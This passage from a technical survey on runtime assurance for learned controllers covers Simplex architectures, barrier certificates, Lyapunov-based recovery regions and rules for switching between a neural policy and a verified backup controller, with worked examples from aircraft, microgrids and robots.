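Stability concerns where the state ends up, while *constraint satisfaction* requires that the state never leave an *allowed set* specified by the designer, such as all positions at least 30 meters from another aircraft. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) relates the two guarantees to a distinction from computer science between safety properties, which mean that bad things never happen, and liveness properties, which mean that good things eventually happen. Staying in a set is a safety property, and converging to a point is a liveness property.

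### Neither guarantee implies the other

Mode 1 of the running pair is stable but can still violate a constraint such as |x₂| ≤ 2. A state that starts at (1, 0) satisfies the constraint, but a quarter turn later it reaches (0, −3.01), which violates it, before converging to the origin. The stability bound for this mode, |x(t)| ≤ √10 e^(−t)|x(0)|, rules out a violation from this start only if the limit is at least 3.16.

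Conversely, the hysteresis cycle from the previous section keeps |x| at or below 1 forever and never settles.

A system can satisfy its constraint and still diverge if the allowed set is unbounded. For example, suppose a vehicle has position y and speed v, its controller sets the acceleration, and the constraint is v ≥ y − 1. The rest position y = v = 0 satisfies this. But at y = 2 the speed must be at least 1, so y increases, which raises the required speed further. From there, y − 1 grows at least as fast as e^t under every controller that respects the constraint. This constraint is contrived, but *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some constraint with this effect.

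### The invariance argument for a Simplex design

The allowed set is usually too large to be invariant. A car moving fast toward a nearby wall is still in the allowed set, but no controller can stop it in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* therefore distinguishes the allowed set from the smaller set of states that a given controller can keep within it forever. In a Simplex design, the recovery region R is this smaller set for the backup controller.

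Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, prove that such a design keeps its constraints. In slightly simplified form, the proof has these premises:

- The system starts in R, all of R lies inside the allowed set, and R is invariant under the backup controller.
- At every sample, the decision module admits the policy's action only if the state will stay in the allowed set until the next sample and be in R at that sample. Otherwise the backup acts.
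- The model predicts the next state correctly, the module finishes its check in time, and the hardware works.

Suppose the state is in R at some sample. If the policy acts, the module's check guarantees that the state stays in the allowed set and is in R at the next sample. If the backup acts, the invariance of R guarantees the same. By induction, the constraints hold at all times.

The proof does not depend on which controller acted before, so it allows a switch at every sample and needs no dwell time. Each induction step covers a full sampling period, which avoids the gap in the two-tank proof, where infinitely many steps covered only two units of time. The proof still holds if the policy is unstable, badly trained or under attack. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that designers can change the policy without repeating the safety verification.

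The running pair can satisfy all the premises. Let mode 1 be the policy and mode 2 the backup, and require |x₁| ≤ 2 and |x₂| ≤ 2. Let R be the set of states with V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² ≤ 4, which mode 2 never leaves. Suppose the module samples fast enough for us to treat its checks as continuous. From (1, 0), the policy acts for 5.6 milliseconds before V₂ reaches 4 and the backup takes over. If the module returns control whenever the state crosses the horizontal axis, the state approaches a loop that crosses this axis at x₁ ≈ ±1.83, once every 88 milliseconds. The state stays in R but never settles, even though both controllers are stable.

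The premise about timing matters in this example because if the first takeover came 5 milliseconds late, the state would swing out to x₁ ≈ −3.2. Errors in the model can have the same effect, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns that a large enough mismatch with the real system invalidates the guarantee. A designer can allow for smaller errors by including a range of disturbances in the model and requiring R to be invariant under all of them.

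If the designer has proved only that each controller is stable, the backup still has invariant sets, the sublevel sets of V₂. But without the module's check on the policy's actions, nothing forces the policy to keep the state inside any one of them. On the destabilizing trajectory, the backup takes over at (0, −3.01), where V₂ is 91, and next at (0, 27.2), where V₂ is about 7,400. Each time, it keeps the state within a sublevel set, but a much larger one than before. With the check in place, the backup would have taken over when V₂ reached 4.

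The divergence of the running pair therefore shows that combining two stable controllers can be unsafe. The invariance argument is unaffected, because it does not depend on the policy being stable and requires the backup only to keep the state in R.

### Barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function is one way to prove that a region is invariant, but it proves more than safety requires. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use a function B of the state that satisfies weaker conditions:

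- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every possible starting state.
- B never increases along a trajectory.

Such a function is a *barrier certificate*. Since B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, the state never reaches an unsafe point.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a version that requires B' ≤ 0 only where B = 0. This version admits more functions, but Ames and colleagues point out that tests on the boundary alone require the gradient of B to be nonzero there. Without that condition, a false certificate can pass. For x' = 1 and B = x³, the derivative B' = 3x² is zero where B = 0, so the test succeeds. But a state that starts at −1 crosses zero after one second, and B becomes positive.

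Many later designs use a function h with the opposite sign, so that h ≥ 0 marks the safe states, and require

h' ≥ −ah

for some a > 0. Then h(t) ≥ e^(−at)h(0), so h never becomes negative. The state may approach the boundary, but h must fall more slowly the closer it gets to zero. If at every state some input satisfies this inequality, h is a *control barrier function*. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of ah.

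A system with one state variable shows how this differs from a Lyapunov function. Let x' = x − x³ and h = 1 − x². Then

h' = −2x²h ≥ −2h

for every x between −1 and 1, so this interval is invariant. But the origin is unstable, and every other state inside the interval moves away from it, toward 1 or −1. No Lyapunov function for the origin exists, because it would make smaller and smaller intervals around the origin invariant too. Ames and colleagues give this as the reason why Lyapunov functions are too restrictive as a general test for safety.

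Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions are still closely related. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) proves that every system that remains safe under small disturbances has a barrier function that is also a Lyapunov function for convergence to a set rather than a point. In the example, states outside the interval from −1 to 1 converge to it.

For a switched system, Prajna and Jadbabaie use one barrier function Bᵢ for each mode. At a switch, the new mode's function must be zero or negative whenever the old mode's function is. The value may increase at the switch, as long as it does not exceed zero. Branicky's condition for multiple Lyapunov functions must compare values from one switch to the next to prevent repeated increases from adding up. Barrier values are always compared with zero, so the number of switches does not matter.

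Yang and colleagues apply this to a water tank whose controller alternates between filling, slow leakage and draining. The level starts between 1 and 9 and must stay between 0 and 11. A solver found the barrier functions in 1.1 seconds, and a separate program verified them in 0.2 seconds. The tank is therefore provably safe, but it is not asymptotically stable because the level keeps rising and falling.

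### A barrier-based Simplex design with a learned controller

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the takeover condition directly from a barrier certificate. A microgrid is a local power network that can run with or without the main grid. The task policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to regulate the voltage of a solar inverter. The backup is a standard proportional controller, called a droop controller, with a polynomial barrier certificate. The voltage must stay within 3 percent of 0.48 kV, and the controllers act every 3.2 milliseconds.

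At each step, the decision module predicts h at the end of the control period η if the policy's action goes ahead:

ĥ = h + ηh' + (η²/2)h'' + …

It then subtracts λ, an upper bound on the series' truncation error. The backup takes over if ĥ − λ ≤ 0, or if the state could, before the next step, leave the range where λ is valid. Evaluating this polynomial takes much less computation than the method of Yang and colleagues, which computes the set of all reachable states at every step.

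The published proof has a gap, because it treats the prediction for the end of the step as a lower bound for the whole step. In principle, h could fall below zero and recover during the step. Using the polynomial's smallest value over the step instead would fix this.

The policy regains control when

h ≥ mη|h'|

and the state is also at least m steps from the edge of its permitted range. At its current rate of change, h would then need at least m steps to reach zero. Damare and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic that does not affect safety. That is true only if the takeover test also covers the policy's first action after its return. In their switching logic, the module applies the test only when the policy is already in control, so a designer should require both conditions for a return.

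They tested the design on a detailed power-system simulator in runs of 10 seconds:

| Power sources | Neural network's average settling time (ms) | Droop controller's average settling time (ms) | Adversarial states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, with main grid | 67.5 | 102.3 | 8 |
| Solar and diesel, without main grid | 76.8 | 108.8 | 6 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, without main grid | 81.1 | 115.7 | 5 |

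The network settled faster than the droop controller in every configuration, and the backup never took over in these runs. To test whether the takeover condition is too cautious, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that keeps raising the voltage. The backup took over after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have passed its limit.

They also searched for adversarial states, at which the network chooses a dangerous action although it behaves safely nearby. Starting from 100,000 states, they found the 19 in the table. All of them led to violations when the network acted alone, and none did with the Simplex design. In the first configuration, the backup then kept control for an average of 7, 11 and 16 steps for m = 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

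During these periods, the design retrains the network. With m = 2, some adversarial states still caused violations when the retrained network acted alone, but with m = 3 or 4 none did. In the experiments, the voltage always settled after retraining with these larger values. The safety theorem does not guarantee this, because it would still hold if takeovers and returns continued forever.

### Getting stuck at the boundary

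A *safety filter* enforces a barrier without a separate backup controller. At each moment, it replaces the policy's action with the closest one that satisfies h' ≥ −ah. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* says that the smooth output of filters eliminates chattering, whereas Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a drawback of filters. Both can be right, since an output that is smooth in the ideal model may still fluctuate with sampling and measurement noise.

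Even a perfectly smooth filter can stop a stable system from reaching its rest position. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show this for a robot whose controller sets its velocity directly. The goal is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 has its center at (0, 3). Without the obstacle, the robot moves in the direction that reduces

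V = 3x₁² + x₂²/2

fastest. At (0, 4.5), the top of the obstacle, this direction is straight down. The constraint rules out any downward motion, so the robot stops.

The robot also returns to this point after a small push to either side. At a small angle φ from the top of the obstacle, V is about 10.1 + 3.4φ², so V is lowest at the top. To get around the obstacle, the robot would first have to increase V, which its controller never does. In the simulation, even a robot that starts at (4, 4) gets stuck.

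Mestres and colleagues show that a filter creates such an unwanted equilibrium exactly at the boundary points where its correction cancels the velocity the policy would produce. For two state variables and a single bounded obstacle, they prove that the number of these points is odd, provided each is either stable or a saddle, to which almost no trajectories converge. There is one more saddle than there are stable points, so at least one unwanted equilibrium always exists. If the policy in the example commands the velocity (−6x₁, −x₂), there are three: the stable one at the top and saddles at about (±1.37, 3.6).

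A filtered system with three state variables can also circle forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle, even though the policy alone would bring it to rest. In a system with two state variables, the designer can prevent such cycles by making *a* large enough.

Reis and colleagues propose rotating V as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the controller never pushes straight into it. In their simulations, the robot then reaches the origin from every starting point they tried. A Simplex design can get stuck in a similar way, as in the earlier example with a single threshold for takeover and return.

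### Whether safety requires stability

Some designers consider stability part of safety. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) counts it among the classical safety properties. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a layered design for unmanned aircraft in which the innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable and the outer layers check its route and mission.

Aviation has a good reason for this, because an aircraft that oscillates more and more widely will eventually exceed its structural limits. A designer can write those limits as constraints, but the invariance argument covers only the constraints that have been written down. A state that converges to a well-chosen rest position also moves away from dangers that nobody listed.

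A system may also stay within its constraints but fail at its task. For example, a delivery robot stuck behind an obstacle avoids collisions but doesn't reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that runtime filters focus mainly on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, which means it can still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

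Endless switching can eventually undermine the safety argument, because it wears out actuators and the invariance proof holds only if the hardware works. A machine could keep within its constraints for months and then violate them because a worn valve no longer follows the backup's commands.

Designers can aim for both stability and keeping within constraints. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves converse theorems for Lyapunov and barrier conditions together, though it notes that people sometimes see the two as competing. The theorems show that suitable functions exist but not how to compute them.

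For the running pair, we can combine the check on the policy's actions with the earlier rule that allows a return only if V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² is a fixed percentage lower than at the previous return. In the loop that crosses the horizontal axis at x₁ ≈ ±1.83, V₁ is about 34 at every return, so the rule would block the next return until V₁ had fallen. The state would then converge to the origin without leaving R.

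## Lyapunov sublevel sets as recovery regions

The invariance proof for a Simplex design needs a recovery region R that lies inside the allowed set and that the state never leaves under the backup controller. A sublevel set of the backup's Lyapunov function meets both requirements if it is small enough. The region V₂ ≤ 4 in the previous example is one such set.

Sha, Seto and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. According to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to let engineers upgrade control software safely while the system was running. Sha set out the underlying principle in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

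In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slower but proven correct. The fast program is safe to use if a verified check confirms that its output is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slower one sorts the data instead. It may be impossible to check whether a controller's command is correct, but one can check whether the command leads to a state from which the backup controller can still recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The more complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

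### Fitting an ellipsoid inside the limits

Let V = xᵀPx be a Lyapunov function for the backup loop x' = Ax. Its sublevel sets V ≤ c are ellipsoids, and the designer wants the largest one that satisfies every limit. Write each limit as |aᵀx| ≤ 1 for some vector a. The largest value of aᵀx on the ellipsoid is

√(c aᵀP⁻¹a),

so the ellipsoid respects the limit exactly when

c ≤ 1/(aᵀP⁻¹a).

If there are several limits, the smallest of these values of c applies. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) credits this test to a 1999 report by Seto and Sha.

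For example, let mode 1 of the running pair be the backup, with V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and the limit |x₂| ≤ 2. Then a = (0, 1/2) and aᵀP⁻¹a = 1/4, so c = 4 and the recovery region is

10x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4.

The state (1, 0) satisfies the limit but has V₁ = 10, so it is not in the region. It is rightly excluded, because mode 1 takes it to (0, −3.01), which violates the limit. The region extends to 0.632 on the x₁ axis, but mode 1 keeps the state within the limit from any starting point up to 0.664, because V₁ decreases slightly during the quarter turn.

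Actuator limits have the same form, because the backup's command u = Gx is also a linear function of the state. For the mass with friction 3, V = 6y² + 3yv + v² decreases under both the soft controller u = −y and the stiff one u = −9y. With limits of 1 on the position, 2 on the speed and 4.5 on the force, the largest permitted values of c are as follows.

| Limit | Soft controller | Stiff controller |
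|---|---|---|
| Position | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Speed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Force | 75.9 | 0.94 |

The stiff controller needs the full force at y = 0.5, so its region stops there. The soft controller's region has 2.7 times the area.

### Choosing the controller and the region together

Since the size of the region depends on both P and the gain G, a designer would like to optimize them together. For a plant x' = Fx + Bu, the Lyapunov condition on P contains the product PBG of two unknowns, so it is not linear. The substitution Q = P⁻¹ and Y = GQ removes the product. With c scaled to 1, the conditions become

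FQ + QFᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ is negative definite,

aᵀQa ≤ 1 for every state limit, and

[Q yᵀ; y u_max²] has no negative eigenvalue for every actuator,

where y is the row of Y for that actuator. These are linear matrix inequalities. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to √(det Q), so the solver maximizes log det Q, which keeps the problem convex, and the gain is G = YQ⁻¹. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, use a version of this program that also allows for disturbances.

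Maximizing the volume alone can produce a very weak backup. Take the unstable plant x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1. The solver can make the region approach |x| ≤ 1, but only by letting G approach −1, at which point the backup barely moves the state back. Adding αQ to the first condition forces V to decay at rate α or faster. The largest region is then

|x| ≤ 1/(1 + α/2).

For α = 2, the gain is −2 and the region is |x| ≤ 0.5, so faster recovery costs half of the region.

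### The takeover condition

At each sample, the decision module must decide whether the policy's command u may act for the next control period h. For a linear plant it can compute the resulting state exactly:

x̂ = e^(Fh)x + (∫₀ʰ e^(Fs) ds) Bu.

The module admits the command if x̂ᵀPx̂ ≤ c and otherwise hands control to the backup. It must also confirm that the state stays within the limits throughout the period. Maderbacher and colleagues do this by adding to the model a state that the system enters when it violates a limit and can never leave, so a violation during the period can still be detected at the end.

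Checking only whether the current state is in the region would trigger the backup too late. Suppose mode 2 of the running pair is the policy, mode 1 is the backup, the region is V₁ ≤ 4, and the control period is 10 milliseconds. At (0, 1), V₁ is 1. One period later, mode 2 has taken the state to about (0.97, 0.94), where V₁ is 10.4. This state still satisfies |x₂| ≤ 2, but the backup would violate that limit if it took over there.

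Wang and colleagues' rule for continuous monitoring switches to the backup when the state is on the boundary and moving outward. In a digital controller, such a rule needs a buffer wide enough for the worst command. For x' = x + u with the region |x| ≤ 0.5 and a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, the backup would have to take over at |x| = 0.357. If the module tests the actual command instead, it can allow u = 0 up to |x| = 0.452.

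### Why ellipsoids leave out recoverable states

In their slides *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) list this buffer among the reasons why ellipsoids are conservative. Another reason is that the ellipsoid excludes every state at which the backup would command more than the actuator can deliver. In the example with gain −2, this excludes |x| > 0.5. But if the actuator stays at its limit, the state obeys x' = x − 1 for x between 0.5 and 1, so it moves back toward zero. The backup can therefore recover from every state with |x| < 1, twice the range the ellipsoid covers.

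The ellipsoid's shape also matters, especially with many state variables. If the allowed set is a cube, the largest ball inside it fills 79 percent of the volume in two dimensions, 31 percent in four and 0.25 percent in ten.

One remedy is to prepare several backup controllers, each with its own ellipsoid. Wang and colleagues let the policy act anywhere in the union of the ellipsoids. At a takeover, the module chooses a backup whose ellipsoid contains the current state.

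Simulating the backup controller from a grid of starting states could reveal the true shape of the recoverable set, but it cannot establish whether states between the grid points are recoverable. It also quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Bak and colleagues calculate that 100 values for each of 11 state variables, at a microsecond per simulation, would take 317 million years to run.

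### Computing reachable states at run time

Bak and colleagues instead let the state leave the ellipsoid if the module can prove the backup will bring it back without violating a limit. The module has to examine only the states the system is about to reach. In the example above, a command that leads to x = 0.7 is acceptable because the backup, at full strength, returns the state to 0.5 in 0.51 seconds, after which the ellipsoid guarantees safety.

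To cover errors in the calculation, the module follows a box of states. The designer supplies a function that bounds the velocity anywhere in a given box. In each step, the algorithm moves every face of the box as far outward as these bounds allow, or inward only as far as they guarantee. If the box ends up inside the ellipsoid without touching a forbidden state, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the calculation with half the step size, which gives a tighter box, until its time runs out. If it still has no proof, the module can hand control to the backup, so imprecision reduces performance but not safety.

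*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tested the method on an inverted pendulum with a limited actuator. The usable region was 227 percent larger than with the earlier approach. The slides give a simulation estimate of 247 percent for the best possible improvement, so little further improvement was possible in this example. The 2016 journal version, which has the same title, describes the region as over twice as large and reports that the calculation also runs in real time on small embedded processors.

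In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) object that such algorithms become more precise the longer they run, while many safety-critical systems need a fixed limit on computing time.

### Extending the region on demand

The adaptive Simplex design by Maderbacher and colleagues starts with a small recovery region, computed in advance as the set of all states that the backup can reach from some initial states. When the policy's command would lead outside this region, the module tries to prove that the backup is safe from the new states too. If it succeeds, it adds those states to the region, along with all the states the backup can reach from them. Over time, the region grows in the parts of the state space that the policy visits.

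Their example has one variable x, which must stay between −3 and 8. In each control cycle, x rises by 2 or falls by 1. The initial region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 2. At x = 2, the policy's next command would raise x to 4. The backup would bring x down again from 4, so the module extends the region to 4. The policy's next command would raise x to 6. This extension fails because the backup has no rule for x = 6 and would let x keep rising past 8. The module therefore looks for a repair, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. Two commands to lower x take it from 6 to 4, so the module adds them to the backup and extends the region to 6. Another repair extends it to 8.

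Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a race car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, an extension less than a second, and an ordinary takeover test about 10 milliseconds. Most extensions happened in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 extensions each. Repairs took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so the researchers recommend doing repairs in simulation before deployment.

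The designer must choose how large a set of states to verify at once. In one test of 15,000 cycles, quadrupling the margin around each new state cut extensions from 2,945 to 803. But larger sets are harder to prove safe, and the backup had to act in 268 cycles, up from 123.

A larger region does not prevent frequent switching. In another experiment, the policy tried to keep two water tanks as full as possible. After the region had been extended a few times, the system switched rapidly between the policy and the backup while the tanks were nearly full.

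### Model errors and disturbances

The ellipsoid is invariant for the model but may not be for the real plant. Suppose the entry −100 in mode 1 of the running pair is really −120. The eigenvalues still have real part −1, so the backup is just as stable. But a state starting at (0.632, 0), on the edge of the region V₁ ≤ 4, reaches x₂ ≈ −2.09 and violates the limit of 2.

Disturbances can make small ellipsoids lose their invariance before large ones, so a designer who shrinks the region to be cautious may lose the guarantee. If a disturbance adds a velocity of size up to δ in any direction, the set V₁ ≤ c remains invariant under mode 1 exactly when δ ≤ √(c/10). This limit is 0.63 for c = 4 and 0.32 for c = 1.

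Pordal and colleagues build the disturbance into the optimization. For a plant x' = Fx + Bu + Ed with |d| ≤ 1, they require that for some λ > 0 the matrix

[FQ + QFᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + λQ  E; Eᵀ  −λI]

has no positive eigenvalue. This implies V' ≤ λ(|d|² − V), so V cannot rise above 1.

Wang and colleagues consider physical damage, such as a damaged wheel that increases a cart's friction. Their backup estimates the effect of the damage and cancels most of it, so that the real state stays within a distance ε of the state that the undamaged model predicts. The module then uses a smaller ellipsoid for takeovers. If p_max is the largest eigenvalue of P, it is enough to require

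√V ≤ √c − ε√p_max.

The predicted state stays in this smaller ellipsoid, and the real state stays in the original one. In the running example, ε = 0.1 reduces the bound on V₁ from 4 to 2.84.

A monitor also triggers a takeover when the plant's motion differs from the model's prediction by more than it would in normal operation. Its estimate does not depend on whether the policy's commands are sensible. In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitch motion, the monitor detected damage within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 percent of cases. The proof assumes that sensors and actuators still work, that the effect of any damage has a known bound, and that a minimum time passes between failures.

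### Constraints that change during operation

A new obstacle can intrude on a region that was safe at design time. Computing a new controller and ellipsoid may take too long, so *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) keeps the controller and P and moves the *reference state* r, the point to which the backup steers. The relevant ellipsoid is then centered at r, with the current state on its boundary.

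Suppose a robot's backup sets its velocity to −(x − r), with the reference r at the origin. The robot is at (1, 0), so the ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1. A wall then appears along x₂ = 0.5 and cuts through the disc. If the robot may stop anywhere, the module sets r to the robot's current position and the disc shrinks to a point. If it may stop only where x₁ ≤ 0.6, the nearest permitted reference is (0.6, 0), and the disc around it has radius 0.4 and does not reach the wall.

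In general, Shen and Wang change coordinates so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball, and look for the permitted reference closest to the current state. Often a formula gives this reference, and otherwise they search for it numerically. The reference must be a state in which the plant can rest, so a moving car cannot use its current state.

In the simulations, this method was 100 to 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, it succeeded in 49.44 percent of cases, while redesign never finished in time. A designer needs another emergency measure for the remaining cases.

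### Blending the two controllers

The filter by Pordal and colleagues replaces the abrupt takeover with a gradual one. With the ellipsoid scaled to V ≤ 1, the command is

(1 − w)u_policy + w u_backup,

where w is 0 up to V = 0.1, rises in proportion to V, and is 1 from V = 0.9 onward. At the boundary only the backup acts, so the ellipsoid remains invariant.

They simulated the filter on a 28-gram quadrotor that must not rotate more than 60 degrees from level. The equations for its rotation are nonlinear, and the error of the linear model is at most sin(θ/4) times the angular velocity, where θ is the largest permitted angle. Including this bound in the optimization gave a valid ellipsoid for all 120 combinations of limits they tried. A cruder method, which replaces the error with one worst-case constant, worked for only 35.

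For comparison, Pordal and colleagues used a standard filter based on a control barrier function:

| Task | Largest rotation with the ellipsoidal filter | Largest rotation with the barrier filter | First violation with the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby target | 21° | 22° | None |
| Distant target | 45° | 180° | 0.54 s |
| Fast circle | 48° | 180° | 1.69 s |

The barrier filter failed because it required more torque than the motors could supply. The ellipsoid accounts for this limit in advance, so the comparison reflects actuator limits more than blending.

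Blending can also keep a system from settling, even if both controllers are stable. Take the pair whose equal average is unstable, with B₁ = [−1 4; 0 −1] as the policy and B₂ = [−1 0; 4 −1] as the backup. A valid recovery region is 5x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. With the same blending rule, the closed-loop matrix is

[−1  4(1−w); 4w  −1].

At w ≈ 0.933, the system matrix has a zero eigenvalue. The state (0.21, 0.79) has this value of w and is an equilibrium, and nearby states converge to it. The system never leaves the recovery region, but it can come to rest near the region's edge instead of at the origin.

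## When control may return to the learned policy

The backup controller provably satisfies all constraints from any state in the recovery region R, whatever the task policy did before, so a takeover there is easy to justify. Returning control to the policy usually has no such proof, because nobody has shown what the policy will do next. If the policy regains control too early, it may drive the state straight back to the edge of R, and the two controllers will start alternating again.

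The original Simplex design disabled a policy after a dangerous command until someone re-enabled it by hand, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers only backup controllers that keep control to the end, and leaves returning control to the policy for future work. Both approaches are safe, but a single false alarm can make the whole mission fail.

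The designer can have the backup return control automatically after a fixed time, once the state reaches a smaller set, or based on a prediction of what the policy would do.

### A timer on the backup alone

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) sets a dwell time for every controller, which it can do because each one is known to stabilize the plant. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues can set one even for learned controllers because their algorithm certifies each controller before using it.

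The learned policy in a Simplex design has no certificate, and forcing it to keep control for a minimum time would block takeovers needed for safety. The minimum can therefore apply only to the backup, which can take over at any moment but must then keep control for at least a time T.

This one-sided timer does not give an ordinary dwell time, since the policy may act for only an instant. It does give an average dwell time. Takeovers and returns alternate, and each return comes at least T after the takeover before it. Two consecutive takeovers are therefore at least T apart, and so are two consecutive returns. An interval of length L contains at most 1 + L/T of each, so the number of switches N satisfies

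N ≤ 2 + 2L/T.

This is an average dwell time of T/2 with a chatter bound of 2.

For the running pair, average dwell times above 1.151 seconds guarantee stability, so a one-sided timer must exceed 2.30 seconds. A slightly shorter timer can fail. If mode 1 is the policy and runs for one quarter turn at a time, and mode 2 is the backup and runs for 45 quarter turns (2.235 seconds), each cycle multiplies the distance from the origin by 10e^(−2.285) ≈ 1.02, so the state slowly diverges.

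The takeover condition, not the timer on the backup, limits how far an unstable policy can carry the state before a takeover. Suppose the backup takes over while its Lyapunov function V is at most c, and V then decays exponentially at rate λ. When the timer runs out after time T, V is at most ce^(−λT), however long the policy acted before the takeover.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, compute the timer from this decay. Their backup steers toward a point between the current state and the origin, and V measures the squared distance to that point. If V falls to at most a fraction β of its value in every step, it gets from V₀ to a chosen level δ within

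ln(V₀/δ) / ln(1/β)

steps, rounded up. For β = 0.8 and V₀/δ = 10, this is 11 steps. On a real four-legged robot, they used a timer of 10 steps.

### Waiting for a smaller set

A timer has to be long enough for the worst takeover state, even if most recoveries are quicker. The decision module can instead measure V and return control when

V ≤ αc,

for some α below 1. The backup needs at most ln(1/α)/λ to get there, so α = e^(−λT) gives the same guarantee as a timer of length T but ends easy recoveries sooner.

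If the policy also has a Lyapunov function, we can choose α so that the policy never triggers another takeover. Let V₁ be the policy's function and V₂ the backup's, and suppose that neither is more than μ times the other. If control returns when V₂ ≤ c/μ², then V₁ is at most c/μ then and only falls afterwards. So V₂ never exceeds c again, and the policy brings the system to rest. For the running pair, μ = 10 and α = 0.01, and the backup takes up to 2.30 seconds to bring V₂ down to this level, the same as the timer found above.

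A designer who has no Lyapunov function for the policy can still choose the smaller set so that no command can take the system out of the safe set for a fixed time. In *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a decision module runs every Δ seconds and gives the backup control if some sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ. The policy regains control only in the smaller set, where no sequence of commands could take the system out that soon, so its first commands after a return need no separate check. *SOTER* also requires that the backup always reach the smaller set eventually, so that the policy regains control, but the safety proof does not use this condition.

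This rule guarantees the policy only one period Δ of control. If the smaller set allowed for kΔ of arbitrary commands instead of 2Δ, the policy would keep control for at least k − 1 periods. For example, a robot might move at up to 1 m/s, stop instantly and check its position every 0.1 seconds, with the backup taking over when a wall is less than 0.2 meters away. If control returns at exactly 0.2 meters, the policy may lose it again at the next check, but if control returns at 1 meter, the policy keeps it for at least 0.9 seconds. This minimum stay never delays a necessary takeover, because the robot cannot get close enough to the wall to need one sooner.

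The price is a longer wait under the backup, and Desai and colleagues leave the choice to the programmer.

Phan and colleagues use a similar rule for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 meters of an obstacle, which is the braking distance plus a margin. Control returns to the learned policy when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away. The extra 0.4 meters is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at full speed. Their general formula for this type of rule mistakenly requires the farthest takeover state, rather than the nearest, to be more than a set distance away.

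### Predicting what the policy will do

Allowing for every possible command is cautious, since the policy would give only one. For an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead simulate the policy from the current state and return control to it if it would not trigger a takeover within a fixed number of steps. If the model is exact and the policy does not change in the meantime, the policy keeps control for at least that long.

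The one-variable example from the discussion of hysteresis shows how the three conditions differ. The state obeys x' = x under the policy and x' = −x under the backup, which takes over at |x| = 1. With V = x² and c = 1, a timer of 1 second, the threshold α = 0.135 and a prediction over 1 second all return control at |x| = 0.37, and the policy then keeps control for 1 second. The conditions no longer all give the same result when one of the controllers is faster or slower than the designer expected. Each entry below gives |x| at the return and how long the policy then keeps control.

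| Case | Timer | Smaller set | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.37, 1 s | 0.37, 1 s | 0.37, 1 s |
| Backup half as fast | 0.61, 0.5 s | 0.37, 1 s | 0.37, 1 s |
| Policy twice as fast | 0.37, 0.5 s | 0.37, 0.5 s | 0.14, 1 s |

The timer does not depend on the state, so it returns control too early when the backup is slow. The smaller set accounts for a slow backup but not for a more aggressive policy. The prediction accounts for both because it runs the policy on a model of the plant, but it would be wrong if the plant had changed and the model had not been updated.

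A prediction also doesn't cover what happens after its horizon. For the running pair, a horizon of half a turn, or 0.1 seconds, is enough, because half a turn under mode 1 takes a state x to −0.905x. If the policy would keep the state in R for that long, it would keep it there forever and the state would converge. For a neural network controlling a nonlinear plant, designers rarely know of a horizon long enough to guarantee this.

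### A 12.45-second timer on a path-following robot

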